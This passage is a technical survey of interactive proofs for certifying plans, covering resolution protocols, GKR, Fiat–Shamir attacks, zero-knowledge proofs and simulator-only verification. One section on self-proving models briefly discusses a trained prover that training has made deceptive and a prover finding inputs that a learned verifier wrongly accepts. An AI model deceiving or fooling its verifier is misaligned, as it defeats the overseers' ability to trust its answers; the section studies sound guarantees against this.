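The standard way to prove this is resolution, which works with clauses such as "x or not y". From "x or A" and "not x or B", it derives "A or B". The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some series of these steps leads to the empty clause, which can't be true.

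For example, suppose a plan flips two coins, x and y, and succeeds if x = 1, if y = 1 or if both are 0. It fails only if "not x", "not y" and "x or y" are all true. Resolving "x or y" with "not x" gives "y", and resolving "y" with "not y" gives the empty clause, so the plan always succeeds.

Resolution proofs can be exponentially long. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and Krasotin, 2024) presents an interactive protocol for Davis–Putnam resolution, a restricted form that removes one variable at a time. To remove x, it resolves every clause that contains x with every clause that contains "not x", then deletes the original clauses. Clean-up steps remove repetitions.

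The usual arithmetization doesn't work here, because the verifier has to be able to carry out a resolution step on the polynomial alone. The protocol instead uses 1 − x for x and x³ for "not x", with products for OR and sums for AND. A clause has the value 0 when it is true. The clauses "x or A", "not x or B" and C then give

(1 − x)A + x³B + C = Bx³ − Ax + (A + C).

Clauses with "not x" contribute to the coefficient of x³, and only clauses with x contribute to the coefficient of x, so the verifier can tell the two kinds apart. If the coefficients of x³ and x are a₃ and a₁, and the constant term is a₀, removing x turns the polynomial into −a₃a₁ + a₁ + a₀. Here the result is AB + C, which represents the clauses "A or B" and C.

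In the example with two coins, the original polynomial is x³ + y³ + (1 − x)(1 − y). Removing x leaves y³ − y + 1, and removing y from that leaves 1. The final number counts the empty clauses, so any value other than 0 proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. An honest run goes backwards through these steps:

| Variable restored | Prover sends | Verifier applies the rule | Random number | New claim |
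|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | y³ − y + 1 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | y = 3 | 25 |
| x | x³ + 2x + 25 | −2 + 2 + 25 = 25 | x = 2 | 37 |

The verifier then evaluates the original polynomial at x = 2 and y = 3. It gets 8 + 27 + 2 = 37 and accepts.

For n variables, the protocol takes n(n + 1)/2 rounds, most of them for clean-up steps. The verifier never reads the intermediate formulas, which can be exponentially large. The protocol needs only one prover and makes no assumption about its honesty or memory. But Davis–Putnam proofs are much longer than the proofs modern SAT solvers produce, so the prover may have far more work.

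### Arbitrary resolution proofs with two provers

*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to Davis–Putnam proofs by adding a second prover. Its protocol, ResCertify, resembles the earlier two-prover protocol for exponentially long tables. The verifier treats the resolution proof as a table and looks up only a few values.

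Three polynomials describe the proof. The first takes a clause number and an assignment, and gives 1 if that clause is true under that assignment. The other two give the numbers of the two clauses from which each derived clause follows. The verifier has to establish several facts:

- The list starts with the clauses of the formula and contains the empty clause at the stated end.
- Each derived clause refers only to earlier clauses, which rules out circular reasoning.
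- No assignment makes a derived clause false while both of the clauses it comes from are true.

Each condition becomes a polynomial that should be zero for all 0/1 inputs. Such a polynomial can still be nonzero elsewhere, as the earlier example x − x² showed. Degree reduction removes this problem, because a polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable is zero on all 0/1 inputs only if it is zero everywhere. The verifier can then test the polynomial at one random point and trace the result back gate by gate, ending with three questions about the polynomials that describe the proof.

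The second prover answers those three questions. It must not have access to the verifier's questions to the first prover, and its answers must not depend on earlier questions. A separate test uses random lines to check that its answers match, or very nearly match, polynomials of degree at most 1 in each variable.

The verifier's time is proportional to the formula's length plus the logarithm of the resolution proof's length. The provers' time is proportional to the proof's length for the main check, and to that length times the number of variables for the separate test.

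Czerner and colleagues tested ResCertify on 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables. For the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than tracecheck, a conventional checker, and the prover's messages were about 1,000 times smaller than the resolution proofs. But the prover took about 150 times as long as picosat, the solver that found the proofs. Neither tracecheck nor picosat is state of the art.

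The tests left out the check on the second prover's answers. The verifier assumed that the solver's output was in the format of a resolution proof, but not that the proof was correct. Even with the full protocol, a verifier can't confirm that two provers are isolated or that a prover has no memory. Czerner and colleagues therefore recommend such protocols for catching errors, not for security against an attacker. ResCertify also doesn't yet cover DRAT, a more flexible proof format that many modern SAT solvers use.

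## Cheaper provers and proofs without a dialogue

The provers in the last section do little more work than a solver, but they depend on finding small diagrams or short proofs. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, gives a different protocol, usually called GKR, for computations written as circuits of additions and multiplications. The prover carries out the computation and then does a moderate amount of extra work. Such proofs are called "doubly efficient" because the prover's time is polynomial in the length of the computation and the verifier needs much less time than the computation itself.

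### Checking a circuit layer by layer

The gates of the circuit form layers, with the output in layer 0 and the input in the last layer. Each gate outside the input layer adds or multiplies the values of two gates in the next layer. Let Vᵢ be the low-degree extension of the values in layer i, so that if g is the number of a gate in that layer, written in binary, Vᵢ(g) is the gate's value.

The prover's claim about the output is a claim about one value of V₀. The two parties turn it into a claim about one value of V₁, then V₂, and so on. The last claim is about the input, and the verifier can check it alone.

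Thaler (2017), in *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation*, gives a simplified equation that links two layers:

Vᵢ(z) = Σ [add(z, b, c) · (Vᵢ₊₁(b) + Vᵢ₊₁(c)) + mult(z, b, c) · Vᵢ₊₁(b) · Vᵢ₊₁(c)].

The sum runs over all pairs of gates b and c in layer i + 1. The wiring polynomials, add and mult, describe the circuit. When z, b and c are gate numbers, add(z, b, c) is 1 if gate z adds the outputs of gates b and c, and 0 otherwise. Mult does the same for multiplication.

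Each layer takes three steps:

1. The parties run sum-check on this sum, which replaces b and c with two random points.
2. The verifier now needs the value of Vᵢ₊₁ at both points. It would have to evaluate the circuit to calculate them, so the prover supplies them.
3. The parties merge the two values into one claim with the line method from the protocol for runs without uncertainty. The prover sends the values of Vᵢ₊₁ along the line through both points, and the verifier checks them against the two supplied values and picks a random point on the line.

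Suppose a layer's polynomial is (1 − x)(1 − y), and sum-check ends at the points (2, 3) and (4, 8), where the values are 2 and 21. The line through them is (2 + 2t, 3 + 5t), and the prover sends 10t² + 9t + 2, which equals 2 at t = 0 and 21 at t = 1. If the verifier draws t = 2, the next claim is that the layer's polynomial equals 60 at (6, 13). A prover that lied about either value would have to send a different quadratic, which could match the true one at at most two values of t.

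For a circuit with S gates, d layers and n inputs, Thaler gives the communication as O(d log S) field elements. The verifier's time is O(n + d log S), plus the time to evaluate the wiring polynomials. The original GKR prover's time was a large polynomial in S, but later versions take about S log S steps. The verifier's work grows with the number of layers but hardly at all with the number of gates, so GKR suits computations that split into many parallel parts.

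### A policy with a million states

Suppose a policy's graph has N = 2²⁰ states, or about a million, and the prover claims that the policy can reach the goal from the start. Goldwasser and colleagues handle claims of this kind by repeatedly squaring a table. Let B[u, v] be 1 if there is a path from u to v of at most k steps, and 0 otherwise. The entry for 2k steps is then

1 − Πw (1 − B[u, w] · B[w, v]),

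where the product runs over every possible midpoint w. This is path halving in the form of a circuit, and 20 squarings cover paths of any useful length. But each squaring needs 2⁶⁰ products. A prover that handled a billion gates per second would need more than 2,000 years, while an ordinary search of the graph takes a few million steps.

A much smaller circuit is possible if every state is close to the goal. Let yₖ(s) be 0 if the policy can reach the goal from s within k steps, and 1 if it can't. If the two possible next states are s′ and s″, then

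yₖ₊₁(s) = yₖ(s′) · yₖ(s″).

Each goal state leads back to itself. One backward step therefore takes a single multiplication per state. For Parcel robot, two steps bring every value to zero:

| k | Door | Room | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The verifier can check all the final values at once by asking for V₀ at a random point. If every y is zero, V₀ is zero everywhere. The policy can then reach the goal from every state, so it is strong cyclic.

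The following estimates apply Thaler's cost formulas to both circuits, with two outcomes per action and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1:

| | Squaring | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path covered | Any length | 30 steps |
| Gates | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 31 million |
| Layers | 460 | 30 |
| Sum-check rounds | 46,000 | 1,200 |
| Data from the prover | 1.3 megabytes | 34 kilobytes |
| Soundness error | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

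### Why the transition table needs a short description

In the backward search, the wiring polynomial mult encodes the transition table, recording which two states can follow each state. The verifier has to evaluate mult at a random point for every layer. With only a plain table, the verifier must read a million rows each time, or about 30 million in all. It could search the graph backwards by itself in about two million steps, so the prover would save it no work.

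The verifier saves time only if it can evaluate the wiring without reading the whole table. A planning model with 20 true/false variables may allow this, because a short formula determines which states can follow each state, and the verifier can arithmetize that formula. Goldwasser and colleagues do something similar for programs that use little memory, where a small circuit can check whether one configuration can follow another. Thaler writes that there seems to be no clean way to describe which circuits have wiring the verifier can evaluate quickly, but that most circuits with some repeated structure do.

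The policy has to be short too. If it is a list with a separate action for each of a million states, the verifier has to read the list.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider a verifier that evaluates the wiring at random points it chooses before seeing the input. It then needs to store only the results. But each set of results can be used for only one proof, because a prover that has learned the random points can cheat the next time.

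### Long runs and rounded numbers

GKR's running times depend on the circuit, and the squaring circuit is huge. For a program with memory M, the prover takes 2^O(M) time, however few steps the program takes. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol whose prover takes time polynomial in the number of steps T. The verifier's time is polynomial in the input length n if the program uses polynomial memory and T is at most n^O(log n). The program could, for example, check a policy.

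Their prover divides the run into segments by naming checkpoints. Random spot checks would probably miss a single false segment, as with the invented path in an earlier section. So the prover first sends checksums of the checkpoints. Either the true checkpoints are far from matching these checksums, or the checksums commit the prover to one particular set of false checkpoints. In the second case, a recursive check of the shorter segments exposes the false set. Both cases leave errors in many places, so a small random sample is likely to find one.

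Success probabilities raise a different difficulty, because software usually calculates them with rounded numbers. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that allows both parties to round. It accepts an honest prover whose answer is within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact value, and with high probability rejects any answer more than a larger distance Δ away. The backwards calculation of success probabilities is a layered circuit, so the protocol could check it.

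A cheating prover could try to shrink its error a little in each round until the error fell within the allowance for rounding. Das and colleagues prevent this by working backwards from the input to set a separate allowance for each check. They also use only points whose coordinates are complex numbers of absolute value 1, where they can bound the errors. Their analysis requires a number of bits of precision that grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, so a long plan would need very precise arithmetic.

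### Commitments in place of a second prover

In the two-prover protocols, the isolated prover serves as a table that nobody can change once the questions begin. A single prover can fill the same role by sending a commitment, a short message that binds it to some data and lets it reveal parts of that data later.

The usual method uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes. The function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. To commit to a table with 2²⁰ entries, the prover hashes neighbouring entries together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. The prover reveals an entry by sending it with the 20 hashes (640 bytes) that the verifier needs to recompute the root. The prover would have to find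 a collision to change an entry without changing the root.

Kilian used this in 1992 to build an argument for any NP computation:

1. The verifier chooses a hash function.
2. The prover writes a probabilistically checkable proof, a long proof in a format where a few random entries are enough to expose a false claim with high probability. It sends only the root of the proof's Merkle tree.
3. The verifier names some random positions.
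4. The prover reveals those entries, and the verifier checks them against the root.

An earlier section described a certificate for lamps and switches that took up 21 gigabytes as a table. With Kilian's argument, the verifier could check it without downloading the table, provided the transition rules were short. The prover would still have to write out a proof even longer than the table.

The argument is sound as long as the prover can't find collisions. An interactive proof such as GKR needs no such assumption.

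### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

Kilian's argument still requires the prover and verifier to exchange messages. In 1986 Fiat and Shamir proposed a way to remove this interaction from any protocol with public coins. Whenever the verifier would send a random number, the prover instead hashes the claim and all the messages so far and uses the result. The prover then sends the whole exchange as one message, and anyone can recompute the hashes and make the verifier's usual checks. Micali applied this idea to arguments like Kilian's to get short proofs with no interaction.

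With a hash, the prover can test false proofs privately before sending one. In Three coins, suppose it wants to convince the verifier of a false success probability, 7/8. Modulo 101, there are 101 linear polynomials whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. In the live protocol, the prover has to pick one, and it succeeds only if the random number happens to suit that choice. With a hash, it can try all 101, and the chance that at least one works is about 63%.

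Larger fields make it impractical to cheat by trying repeatedly. For polynomials of degree 6 and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, a cheating prover would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ tries, which specialised hardware could manage. With the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, it would need about 3 × 10³⁷ tries.

The usual security proof treats the hash as a truly random function, an assumption called the random oracle model. Real hash functions are fixed programs, so using one relies on the belief that no prover can exploit the difference.

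Kalai and Raz reduced GKR to one question and one answer without Fiat–Shamir. Their method uses private information retrieval, which looks up a database entry without revealing which one. The prover prepares databases of its answers to all possible questions, and the verifier privately looks up the answers it needs. The databases are small enough to prepare because each GKR answer depends on only the last few random bits. Only the verifier that wrote the hidden questions can check the result.

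Some versions of private information retrieval are secure only if lattice problems, such as learning with errors, are hard to solve. Merkle trees and Fiat–Shamir use hash functions instead, so an efficient attack on lattice problems wouldn't affect them.

### When Fiat–Shamir fails

Researchers had long known of protocols that are sound with a random oracle but unsound with every real hash function, but all of these had been built to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) found the same weakness in a standard argument based on GKR, which working systems use. For any hash function, they can construct a circuit and a convincing proof of a false claim about the circuit's output. They can also convert any circuit into another that computes the same function but for which a false proof exists.

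A verifier that writes the planning model and its circuit is less exposed to the attack than one that accepts a circuit from the prover. But in planning, the prover often supplies the policy, which becomes part of the circuit. Two policies that choose the same action in every state could therefore differ in whether a false proof exists for them.

Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, writes that the situations in which the attack works are still highly contrived, but that it rules out general proofs of security for Fiat–Shamir. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, has since extended the attack to systems that generate the statement to be proved by running a program, which the attacker may have written. The remedy for these systems is to derive the first hash from the generated statement instead of the program. Fenzi proves that this makes the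 system as sound as the underlying protocol, but it doesn't repair a protocol that is already unsound, such as the one based on GKR.

A verifier that can stay online avoids the problem by drawing its own random numbers. Fiat–Shamir is needed only for a proof that will be stored or passed on to others.

### Hiding the plan

A company that sells plans may want to prove that a plan works before revealing it. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true.

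Ordinary sum-check is not zero-knowledge. In Three coins, the honest prover's first message, 3X + 1, reveals that one string succeeds when x₁ = 0 and four succeed when x₁ = 1. Chiesa and colleagues developed a version that hides such partial sums. Its prover commits to a number by choosing a random polynomial whose values add up to that number, and the verifier may look up only some of the values. The prover can later use sum-check to reveal the number.

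Any interactive proof can be made zero-knowledge if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. However, Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues argue in *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) that the general method for doing this is too slow for real problems when applied to the IP = PSPACE protocol. They instead start from proofs that solvers for quantified formulas already produce.

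The false formula from an earlier section, ∃y ∀x (x and y have the same value), can serve as an example. Suppose that y is an action and x is a situation that the agent can't observe. The formula means that some action suits both situations. Its clauses are "not x or y" and "x or not y". A solver can refute it in two steps:

1. The opponent chooses x after seeing y, and can always pick the value that doesn't help. The solver may therefore delete x from both clauses, which leaves "y" and "not y".
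2. Resolving these two clauses gives the empty clause, so the formula is false.

Karthikeyan and colleagues represent each clause as a polynomial whose roots encode the clause's variables and their signs. The verifier can then check each step with arithmetic on hidden polynomials. To prove that a formula is true, the prover refutes its negation.

Their other protocol proves that the prover knows a winning strategy, which in planning can be the plan itself. In the example, the opponent's strategy is to set x to the opposite of y. Substituting this into the clauses again gives "y" and "not y". The prover must show that the strategy uses only choices made earlier and that the resulting formula is unsatisfiable. The protocol hides the strategy but reveals its size.

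On a standard benchmark, Karthikeyan and colleagues obtained proofs or strategies for 392 false formulas. Within 100 seconds, their protocols verified 72% of evaluations from resolution proofs and 82% of winning strategies. These percentages exclude formulas without a proof or strategy. The researchers also tested problems from conformant planning, where a fixed sequence of actions must work for every possible starting state and outcome. Verifying these took up to 1,200 seconds.

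### Learned models as provers

A learned planner may be good at finding policies but unable to prove anything about them. The simplest arrangement is to give its policy to a separate solver, such as iSMC, which acts as the prover. The solver has to be able to analyse the policy, which may be hard if the policy is a large neural network.

The alternative is to train the model to answer the verifier's questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes work by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum on "self-proving models", which give an answer and then use an interactive proof to show that it is correct. Soundness has its usual meaning, but completeness holds only on average over a distribution of inputs, so the model may fail to prove some of its correct answers.

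This weaker completeness matters for long protocols. In the backward-search example, a model that gave the right polynomial 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,200 rounds in about 30% of attempts. Allowing ten independent attempts would raise this to about 97% and increase the soundness error at most tenfold, to about 10⁻¹⁴. Having the model suggest an invariant or a ranking function and leaving the exact arithmetic to an ordinary program may be more practical.

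Soundness doesn't depend on how the model was trained, because it covers every possible prover, including one that training has made deceptive. The verifier is a fixed program, and its probability of error depends only on its own random numbers. The random numbers have to be fresh in every training run, since a model could learn the answers to repeated questions. With an argument, the guarantee also requires that the model can't break the hash function.

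None of this holds automatically if the verifier is also a trained network, as in neural interactive proofs. A prover might then find inputs that the verifier wrongly accepts, and testing the verifier against known provers can't rule this out. Computations that consult a human judge or a simulator need different protocols, which a later section describes.

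## What can be checked when the model is only a simulator

In all the methods so far, the verifier has a written planning model, but often no such model exists. A robotics team may have only a simulator, a program that runs the plan and reports whether it succeeded, and for some plans the only test is an expert's opinion. Simulators and experts are both oracles, because the verifier can query them but can't see how they reach their answers. A prover can still help a verifier that has only an oracle check some claims, but not the claim that a plan always succeeds.

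### What the earlier protocols require

The verifier needs a description of the starting state, the outcomes of each action, the goal and the policy, and it has to trust that description. A prover that supplied the description could prove a true claim about the wrong model. In Parcel robot, for example, the prover could list the door as a goal, and the robot would then succeed without moving.

The verifier also has to calculate something from the description:

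| Method | What the verifier calculates |
|---|---|
| Invariant and ranking function | Every outcome of the policy's action in each state |
| Numerical certificate | The exact probability of each outcome |
| Sum-check | One value of the unrolled plan's polynomial |
| IP = PSPACE protocol | One value of the polynomial Φ |
| GKR | One value of the wiring polynomials for each layer |

The last three rows require values at random numbers, which are almost never all 0 or 1. A simulator only provides information about real runs, so it generally can't supply these values.

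Suppose the simulator takes a string of n random bits and returns 1 if the plan succeeds with those bits and 0 if it fails. In Three coins, the verifier can run it on (0, 1, 1) but not on (10, 7, 4), which isn't a possible result of three coin flips. The verifier could calculate the polynomial's value at (10, 7, 4) from the simulator's outputs, but it would need all eight. For instance, if the plan succeeded on (0, 0, 0) instead of failing, the value would change from 61 to 0 modulo 101. For n bits, all 2ⁿ outputs affect the value unless one of the random coordinates is 0 or 1.

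This simulator lets the verifier choose the random bits. Many real simulators allow this by accepting a "seed", but some generate their own bits, and the verifier can't choose the randomness in the physical world either.

### One hidden failure

Simulators A and B each model a plan that uses n random bits. A reports success for every n-bit string, while B reports failure on one string, z, and success on all others. The prover claims that the plan always succeeds, which is true for A and false for B.

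When the simulator is B, a dishonest prover can give exactly the answers that an honest prover would give for A. The verifier then sees the same messages and the same simulator results as it would with A, unless it queries z. If z is a random string and the verifier makes at most q queries, it queries z with probability at most q/2ⁿ. Therefore

probability of accepting the false claim ≥ c − q/2ⁿ,

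where c is the probability that the verifier accepts the honest prover's claim about A. This is an average over all strings z, so every protocol has at least one z for which the bound holds.

With 40 random bits, the verifier catches the lie with probability below one in a million if it makes a million queries, and below 0.1% if it makes a billion.

The bound depends only on the number of queries, so it holds regardless of how long the verifier computes, how many rounds the protocol has, or whether the verifier's coins are secret. It also covers certificates. The prover doesn't have to know z, so an honest but mistaken prover could mislead the verifier in the same way.

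Adding more provers doesn't help if they all lie. An honest opponent could point out z, which is the idea behind debate, which the next section covers. The verifier needs only one query to confirm that the plan fails on z, so it is still easy to prove that a plan *can* fail.

The limit matters only when there are too many strings for the verifier to try. With 20 random bits there are about a million, and the verifier can run the simulator on all of them without a prover.

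### Why IP = PSPACE does not apply

In *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* (1988), Sipser and Fortnow turned an argument of this kind into a theorem. They constructed an oracle for which some coNP problem has no interactive proof, even though both the prover and the verifier can query it.

Fortnow (1989), in *Complexity-Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems*, extended the result to several provers. The problem is to decide whether the oracle answers yes to every string of length n. The oracle has to defeat every possible verifier, so the construction goes through a list of them and deals with each at its own length n, chosen so that 2ⁿ is more than three times the number of queries the verifier can make. It first supposes that the oracle answers yes to every string of that length. There are then two cases:

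- If no prover can get the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3, the oracle keeps these answers. The claim is true, but nobody can prove it to this verifier.
- If some prover can, the construction picks a string that the verifier queries in fewer than a third of its runs, and changes the answer to no. The claim is now false, but the same prover still succeeds in more than a third of runs.

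Either way, the verifier fails to meet the definition of an interactive proof.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that random oracles cause trouble too, not just specially built ones. A random oracle almost never answers yes to every string, so the proof uses a claim that is true for about 37% of random oracles. It takes 2^(n/2) separate blocks of n/2 consecutive strings and claims that every block contains at least one no answer. For large n, any given verifier is wrong about this claim for at least a third of oracles. The probability that it is right at every length is therefore zero.

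A proof in complexity theory "relativizes" if it still works when every machine in it can query the same oracle. Most proofs do. Sipser and Fortnow found an oracle relative to which IP doesn't contain all of coNP. Since coNP is part of PSPACE, IP is smaller than PSPACE relative to that oracle. Without an oracle, IP = PSPACE, so the proof of this equality can't relativize. It has to use the written rules of the computation rather than only run the computation as a black box.

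Fortnow recalls in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that the two researchers had conjectured from their oracle that some coNP problems have no interactive proofs. The counting protocol, which Fortnow co-authored, disproved this in 1989.

Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues explain in *Relativization* that each step of an ordinary computation depends on only a few nearby symbols, so a short formula can describe the whole run, and the prover and verifier can turn that formula into a polynomial. The result of an oracle query, however, depends on the whole string at once, and no formula is available for it. They also note that a program with polynomial memory has time to query all 2ⁿ strings one after another, while a verifier can query only polynomially many in a run. An honest prover can therefore learn whether the plan always succeeds but has no way to convince the verifier.

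### Estimating the success probability by sampling

A verifier that accepts a small error can do without a prover. It runs the simulator k times with fresh random bits and uses the fraction of successes as its estimate. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, review methods for choosing k. The simplest is the Okamoto bound, also known as the Hoeffding bound. The estimate is within ε of the true probability, except with probability at most δ, if

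k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, this gives about 73,000 runs, whether the model has ten states or 2³⁰⁰. Reducing δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only about doubles the number of runs, to 142,000, while making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many.

Budde and colleagues found that many software tools use confidence intervals that miss the true value more often than their stated confidence level allows. One is the textbook Wald interval, which relies on the central limit theorem and has zero width when every run succeeds. If a plan fails 1% of the time, there is about a 61% chance that 50 runs in a row succeed, and the interval then contains only a failure probability of zero. Sampling until the interval looks narrow enough is also unsound, because the interval's width depends on the results so far. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson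 interval, which is always sound and usually needs fewer runs than the Okamoto bound.

Sampling also requires runs that end. With a step limit h, each run stops after at most h steps. Without a limit, the sampling procedure has to detect when the agent has entered a set of states that it can never leave and that contains no goal state, which can require storing nearly every state in the model. Some runs are also too long to simulate, such as those of a policy that takes 2³⁰⁰ steps.

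### What a record without failures proves

Suppose N independent runs all succeed. If the plan fails with probability p, the probability that all N runs succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). The verifier can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that p is at most ln(1/δ)/N.

| Runs, all successful | Failure probability at most (95% confidence) | Failure probability at most (confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶) |
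|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 14 in a million |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 14 in a billion |

To show with 95% confidence that a plan fails less than once in a billion runs, the verifier needs three billion successful runs. If each takes a second, that is about 95 years.

A prover can reduce the number of simulator queries the verifier needs by at most a factor of about three. Suppose the plan fails on a randomly placed fraction p of the strings, and the prover behaves as if there were no failures. Each query finds a failure with probability p, so q queries catch the prover with probability at most qp. To catch it 95% of the time, the verifier needs at least 0.95/p queries, compared with about 3/p for sampling alone.

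### Proving that a small probability is not smaller still

A prover is much more useful when the claim is that successes are common enough. Suppose the prover claims that a plan with 40 random bits succeeds with probability at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. To reliably rule out a probability of half that or less by sampling alone, the verifier would need hundreds of millions of runs.

Goldwasser and Sipser's set lower-bound protocol needs about 1,800. Let S be the set of strings on which the plan succeeds, and let K be the claimed minimum size of S, which is 2²⁰ here. The protocol uses random hash functions with the property that the hashes of any two different strings are independent and uniformly random. To build such a function, the verifier can multiply the string by a random table of bits and add a random string, all modulo 2. It chooses the number of possible hash values, 2ᵏ,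 to be between 2K and 4K. Each round then has three steps:

1. The verifier sends a random hash function h and a random hash value y.
2. The prover replies with a string x in S such that h(x) = y, if there is one.
3. The verifier calculates h(x) and runs the simulator on x. The round counts as a pass if h(x) = y and the plan succeeds.

The verifier can't count S, but a larger set covers more of the possible hash values, so the prover passes more often. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* gives the calculation. Let p = K/2ᵏ, which is at most 1/2.

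- If S has at most K/2 strings, they cover at most K/2 hash values, so any prover passes with probability at most p/2.
- If S has at least K strings, take K of them. On average, p of these strings hash to y. The average number of pairs that both hash to y is at most p²/2. The chance that at least one string hashes to y is therefore at least p − p²/2, which is at least 3p/4.

In the example, the verifier can use 2²¹ hash values, so p = 1/2. An honest prover passes at least 37.5% of rounds on average, and a dishonest one at most 25%. With 1,800 rounds and a pass mark of 31.25%, the chance of a wrong decision is below one in a million in either case. In each round, the verifier runs the simulator once, while the prover may have to search all 2⁴⁰ strings.

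The two parties can narrow the gap between K and K/2 by asking about several runs at once. If S shrinks by 1%, the number of lists of 70 successful strings roughly halves, because 1.01⁷⁰ is about 2. The verifier therefore runs the same protocol on lists of 70 strings, and each round takes up to 70 runs of the simulator.

The protocol works only if the verifier can choose the simulator's random bits. Otherwise the verifier can't confirm that the plan succeeds on the string of bits the prover has named.

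### Why small failure probabilities stay out of reach

The set lower-bound protocol is impractical for proving that failures are rare by showing that the set of successes is nearly as large as possible. To distinguish a plan that never fails from one that fails once in a billion runs, each list would need about 690 million strings, and the verifier would have to run the simulator on all of them in every round.

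Fortnow's thesis also contains a protocol for proving that a set is small. The verifier has a random member of the set, s, that the prover doesn't know. It sends a random hash function and the hash of s, and the prover has to name s. If the set is small enough, s is usually the only member with that hash, but if the set is much larger, many members share the hash and the prover can only guess.

To use this on failures, the verifier would need a random failing string that the prover hadn't seen. If the plan fails once in a billion runs, finding such a string takes about a billion runs of the simulator, and those runs already give the verifier a rough estimate of the failure probability.

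### Giving the verifier a low-degree extension

Fortnow later showed that IP = PSPACE holds again for oracles that also provide a low-degree extension of their answers. The parties arithmetize their formula as before and substitute the extension wherever the formula refers to the oracle. In the last step, the verifier queries the extension at the random numbers to get the value it needs.

In the hidden-failure example, let F be a polynomial of degree at most 2 in each variable that extends the function equal to 1 when the plan fails and 0 when it succeeds. The prover claims that the values of F over all 2⁴⁰ strings add up to zero. If the plan fails on exactly one string, the sum is 1 and the claim is false. Sum-check modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 accepts this false claim with probability at most 80/(2⁶¹ − 1), or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The verifier queries F at only one point, which is enough because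 the single failure changes F at almost every point.

If the simulator carries out one step at a time, the verifier needs more queries. Each variable in the next state is a separate function with its own extension. For a plan with 20 steps and 40 state variables, the formula refers to these functions 800 times, so the verifier makes 800 queries in the last step of its check.

Fortnow gave the same oracle to every machine, including the PSPACE machine whose answer the prover has to justify. That machine can query the extension too, so the oracle also has to contain an extension of the extension, and so on. Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization*, avoid this by giving the extension only to the verifier. This suits planning, where the claim is about ordinary runs and only the check uses other points. They showed that the counting, PSPACE and two-prover protocols all work in this setting.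 *An axiomatic approach to algebrization* identifies the property of Fortnow's oracles that the proof needs, which is roughly that low-degree polynomials can check the answers to NP problems.

Aaronson and Wigderson proved that, even with access to an extension, a verifier without a prover can still need a number of queries proportional to 2ⁿ to find out whether any string fails. Suppose the verifier has queried t points of F and received 0 each time. Some polynomial of degree 1 in each variable is 0 at all t points but 1 on at least 2ⁿ − t of the 0/1 strings. Let z be one of those strings. The product of this polynomial and the one that is 1 at z and 0 at every other 0/1 string is an extension with a single failure, at z. It matches every answer the verifier has received.

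The argument needs an extension of degree 2. If the extension has degree 1 in each variable, its value with every variable set to ½ is the failure probability, as with decision diagrams, so one query gives the answer even without a prover. Calculating such an extension is therefore as hard as counting the failures.

### Who could supply the extension

The simulator's owner could calculate an extension from its source code by replacing each logic gate with arithmetic. One query would then take about as much computation as one run. But each layer of gates can double the degree, so the extension of a 30-layer simulator could have a degree of about a billion, and the prover's messages would be far too long to read. Giving each gate its own auxiliary variable avoids this problem, but the verifier needs the list of gates to do so. It would then have a written model and could use the earlier protocols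 directly.

The verifier also has to trust the owner to extend the right function. With an expert or a physical test there is no source code, and a coin flip with the value 10 has no meaning. Anyone could calculate the extension from all 2ⁿ ordinary answers, but a verifier that had them wouldn't need a proof.

If the prover supplies the extension, the verifier must check that the supplied function is a low-degree polynomial, or very close to one, and that it agrees with the simulator on every 0/1 string. Random tests can establish the first property, provided the function is fixed in advance, as in the two-prover protocol. But the hidden failure can still escape the second check. A dishonest prover can supply a low-degree polynomial that matches simulator A when the real simulator is B, which differs from A on one 0/1 string. Comparing the polynomial with B on q strings finds the difference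 with probability at most q/2ⁿ.

The two-prover protocol avoids this problem because its verifier can check the polynomial against written rules, which a simulator doesn't provide.

### A proof about a description

If a plan succeeds in a million random runs of the simulator, then with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ it fails there with probability at most about 0.0014%, or one run in 72,000. The verifier could get the same bound by writing its own description of the simulator, asking for a proof that the plan always succeeds according to the description, and checking that the two agree on a million random strings. The proof rules out failure only on strings where the description matches the simulator, and the test shows, with the same confidence, that they disagree on at most about one string in 72,000.

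A proof gives certainty only about the model as described. The simulator is also a model, and neither proofs nor simulated runs can show how closely it matches the real robot.

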